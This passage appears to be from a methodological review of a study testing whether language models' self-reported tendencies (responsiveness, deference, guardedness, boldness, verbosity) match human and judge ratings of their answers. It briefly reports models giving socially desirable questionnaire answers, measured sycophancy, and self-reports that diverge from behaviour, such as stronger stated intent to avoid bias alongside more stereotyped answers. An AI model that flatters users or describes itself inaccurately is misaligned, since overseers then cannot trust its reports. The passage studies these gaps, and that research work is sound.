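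The questionnaire was highly reliable. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and the models' scores from the first and last 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more. But the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Human and judge ratings agreed much better, with an average correlation of 0.51, so the low correlation with self-reports isn't just a result of meaningless human ratings.

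| Trait | Correlation of self-reports with human ratings | Reliability of the models' average human ratings | Correlation corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | about −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded. Self-reports had also failed to predict models' advice in STAR, but the self-report statements in STAR came from human questionnaires. Contreras's result suggests that replacing such statements with ones about models isn't enough to make self-reports match other measures.

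The results for individual traits are imprecise. With 25 models, each confidence interval extends about 0.35 to 0.45 on either side of the estimate, and all five include zero. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40. Several models come from the same families, so the effective sample is smaller than 25.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

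Noise in the human ratings lowers their correlation with anything else. Charles Spearman proposed a correction in 1904 that estimates the correlation without the noise:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

To estimate the reliability of the self-reports, Contreras used the correlation between the two halves of the runs, which is so close to 1 that it hardly affects the result. For the human ratings, he randomly divided each model's ratings into two halves and correlated the two sets of averages across the 25 models. If this correlation is h, the reliability of the full set of ratings is 2h/(1 + h). The reliability of 0.31 for verbosity therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.18 between the two halves.

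The corrected correlation for verbosity is then 0.40/√0.31, or about 0.71. With ratings this noisy, even a perfect questionnaire would be expected to reach a correlation of only √0.31, or about 0.56, and this one reached 71% of that. For guardedness, the human ratings were the most reliable of the five and the correlation was still negative, so noise is a poor explanation for that result.

The corrected correlation for verbosity is uncertain because it depends on the true reliability of the ratings. It would be 0.89 if that reliability were 0.20, and 0.57 if it were 0.50.

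The verbosity result also depends heavily on one model. GPT-5.4 Nano had by far the lowest self-reported verbosity, 3.7 standard deviations below the average, and human raters also rated it the least verbose. The scores for each model in the paper's appendix give a correlation of about 0.35 between self-reports and human ratings, slightly below the reported 0.40. Without GPT-5.4 Nano, the correlation falls to about 0.11. Self-reported verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

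### Could response bias explain the high reliability?

Contreras reverse-keyed about half of the statements for each tendency to control for a bias towards agreeing. But the factor analysis regrouped the statements so that all those within a factor are scored in the same direction. Disagreement always raises the scores for responsiveness and deference, and agreement always raises the other three. The scores therefore lose the protection that reverse-keyed statements provide against response bias, which dominated models' scores on many inventories designed for humans.

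Some statements within a factor contradict each other. One responsiveness statement is that the model treats instructions as a starting point, and another is that it follows them exactly. A model that disagrees with both is scored as responsive each time. A model also gains points for boldness both when it agrees that it states things plainly without qualification and when it agrees that it adds reminders that individual situations differ.

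A general tendency to agree would lower a model's scores for responsiveness and deference and raise the others. The three largest correlations between the factor scores have the signs this bias would produce: −0.64 between deference and guardedness, −0.63 between responsiveness and boldness, and 0.43 between responsiveness and deference. But the other seven are weak, at most 0.28 in size, and a single strong bias would have affected them too. So response bias probably explains only part of the pattern.

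Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may inflate the alphas, but reports that the gaps between forward and reverse items within each factor are at most 0.22 points. If these gaps are averages over all the models, they could be small even if some models tend to agree and others to disagree. The original sets of 20 statements are roughly balanced, so they could be used to estimate each model's bias.

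Models may also recognise which answer makes an assistant look good. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities they assigned to different replies to everyday questions. The questionnaire answers were consistent across items, but the replies were not. Song and colleagues attribute this to questionnaire wording that reveals the trait being tested and invites a socially desirable answer.

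Writing statements for models doesn't remove that problem. Many of the deference statements describe good practice, such as giving direct corrections. The models largely agreed with these statements, so all 25 scored below 2 out of 5 for deference.

### Ratings and choices rank the models differently

The 60 scenarios allow a comparison between models' self-ratings and their choices. Each scenario had four possible responses that expressed the tendency to different degrees, and the model had to select the one it would be most likely to give. The options appeared in shuffled order each time to counter position bias.

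Models' self-ratings for a tendency were almost uncorrelated with the strength of the responses they chose, with an average correlation of −0.067. This is a concern for choice-based measurement because asking models to choose between concrete responses, instead of rating themselves, can produce an unrelated ranking for a trait with the same name. The questionnaire's high reliability also may not extend to other questions about the same tendency.

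The result doesn't show which ranking is better. Contreras compared only the rated statements with the human ratings, so it is unknown how well the scenario choices predict behaviour. Each tendency also had only five scenarios, and the details of a scenario may have affected the choices as much as the tendency did. Since the scenario data are public, other researchers could compare the choices with the human ratings of the models' answers.

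### Asking about a specific behaviour

More specific questions predict behaviour better in some conditions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced questions about broad traits with questions about specific intentions, based on the theory of planned behaviour. The theory holds that people's intentions predict their actions best when the question names the exact action. For example, they might ask whether a model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it is cautious.

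Eleven models did tasks that measured risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was 0.22 for risk-taking, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty, with a pooled average of 0.40. For the Big Five, the best correlations with behavior on these tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07. For implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, so a model tended to give more stereotyped answers when it had stated a stronger intention to avoid bias.

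These correlations describe how one model's answers and behaviour vary together across about 54 settings, whereas Contreras compared different models. The model's answers also stayed in the conversation during the task, so it could act in line with what it had just written. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the correlations collapsed for most models, most sharply for sycophancy and less so for honesty and implicit bias. Contreras used a new conversation for every item, which is a harder test and closer to how a developer would want to use a questionnaire.

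### When self-reports agree with judges but not with people

Self-reports clearly correlated with the judges' ratings only for responsiveness, at 0.53. Self-reports of responsiveness had a correlation of 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who validated the responsiveness scale against judges alone would therefore trust it much more than one who validated it against human raters.

Contreras suggests that the judges and the tested models may have learned a similar standard for how a helpful assistant sounds. A model could describe itself according to that standard and write in a style that the judges recognise, even if people don't find its answers especially responsive. Preventing judges from rating their own providers' models wouldn't remove that standard.

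Length and formatting don't seem to explain why the judges' ratings correlate with the self-reports. The correlation rose to 0.67 after adjusting for word count, formatting and exclamation marks.

The evidence for a shared bias is still limited. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042, which rises to 0.21 when multiplied by five to correct for testing five traits. Correcting for noise in the human ratings also raises 0.18 to 0.26. The judges' averages cover all 2,500 answers but the human averages cover only 300, so some of the difference may come from the different sets of answers.

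A stricter test asks whether one underlying trait could explain all three measures. Suppose that self-reports, judges' ratings and human ratings have correlations of a, b and c with that trait, none of them negative, and that nothing else connects them. Then

- self-reports and judges' ratings correlate at a × b
- judges' ratings and human ratings correlate at b × c
- self-reports and human ratings correlate at a × c.

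Multiplying the first two correlations gives a × b² × c. Since b² can't exceed 1, this product can't exceed a × c, the expected correlation between self-reports and human ratings. The first two correlations were observed to be 0.53 and 0.59, so the third should be at least 0.31. The observed value is lower, at 0.18, but the confidence interval for the difference (−0.36 to +0.07) includes zero. A single trait measured with different amounts of noise could therefore still explain the results.

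An earlier version of the paper claimed to have ruled it out. Contreras then found that the factor scores had combined statements running in opposite directions, and the corrected scores gave only suggestive evidence. Readers can reasonably treat agreement between judges and self-reports as weak evidence of validity, but this study doesn't establish that the two share a bias.

### Do judges confuse verbosity with length?

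The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the average length of a model's answers, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Contreras concludes that the judges' ratings depend almost entirely on length, while people give length moderate weight.

Noise may explain much of the difference between the judges' 0.87 and the human raters' 0.44. The human verbosity ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for this raises 0.44 to about 0.79 (0.44/√0.31), assuming that average length is measured almost perfectly. The corrected figure is uncertain, and the judges' ratings also contain some noise, but the difference would be much smaller if both sets of ratings were equally reliable.

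Basing ratings on length can also be reasonable. All the models answered the same messages, and a long answer to the question of when the Roman Empire fell probably contains more than the user asked for. But it would be a mistake for a message such as a request for a thriller scene with realistic detail, where the user may have wanted a long answer.

### Single answers and model averages

People and judges agreed much less about individual answers than about models' averages. The table compares them on the same 300 answers. The two columns use different statistics, so their values aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is clear for boldness and deference.

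| Trait | Agreement on single answers (intraclass correlation) | Agreement on model averages (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Averaging helps because errors about different answers partly cancel. Each model had a median of 37 human ratings. If differences between models account for 2% of the variance in single ratings and the rest is independent noise, an average of 37 ratings has a reliability of 37 × 0.02 / (1 + 36 × 0.02), or about 0.43. This is within the range that Contreras found for the human averages. A judge may therefore be useful for comparing how bold two models are in general but unreliable for deciding whether a particular answer is bold.

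People also disagreed with each other about single answers. For responsiveness, the intraclass correlation was 0.18 for the raters' combined scores and 0.49 for a single judge. As in the general audits of judges, the judge's higher consistency doesn't show that its ratings are closer to what people think.

The agreement in the table is probably higher than it would be for typical answers. Contreras chose the 300 answers to include low, middle and high scores from the judges, and a wide range of scores tends to raise correlations. For guardedness, the correlation was 0.63 when the judges' averages covered all 2,500 answers.

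The scores listed for individual models in the appendix also cast doubt on the reported human–judge correlations. On responsiveness, the listed scores have a correlation of only about 0.10, not the reported 0.59, and on verbosity the correlation is slightly negative. The list may contain judge scores from an earlier analysis, but someone should recompute the correlations from the released data before relying on the average of 0.51.

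Another limitation is that the study used only 20 messages, four per trait, which were carried over from an earlier set of tendencies and reassigned to the five factors. When Contreras looked only at the four messages meant for responsiveness, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings changed from 0.18 to −0.42. But the human averages for those messages had a reliability of about zero, so the change can't be interpreted. A larger set of messages, with more ratings of each answer, would be a fairer test of whether models' self-reports match human ratings.
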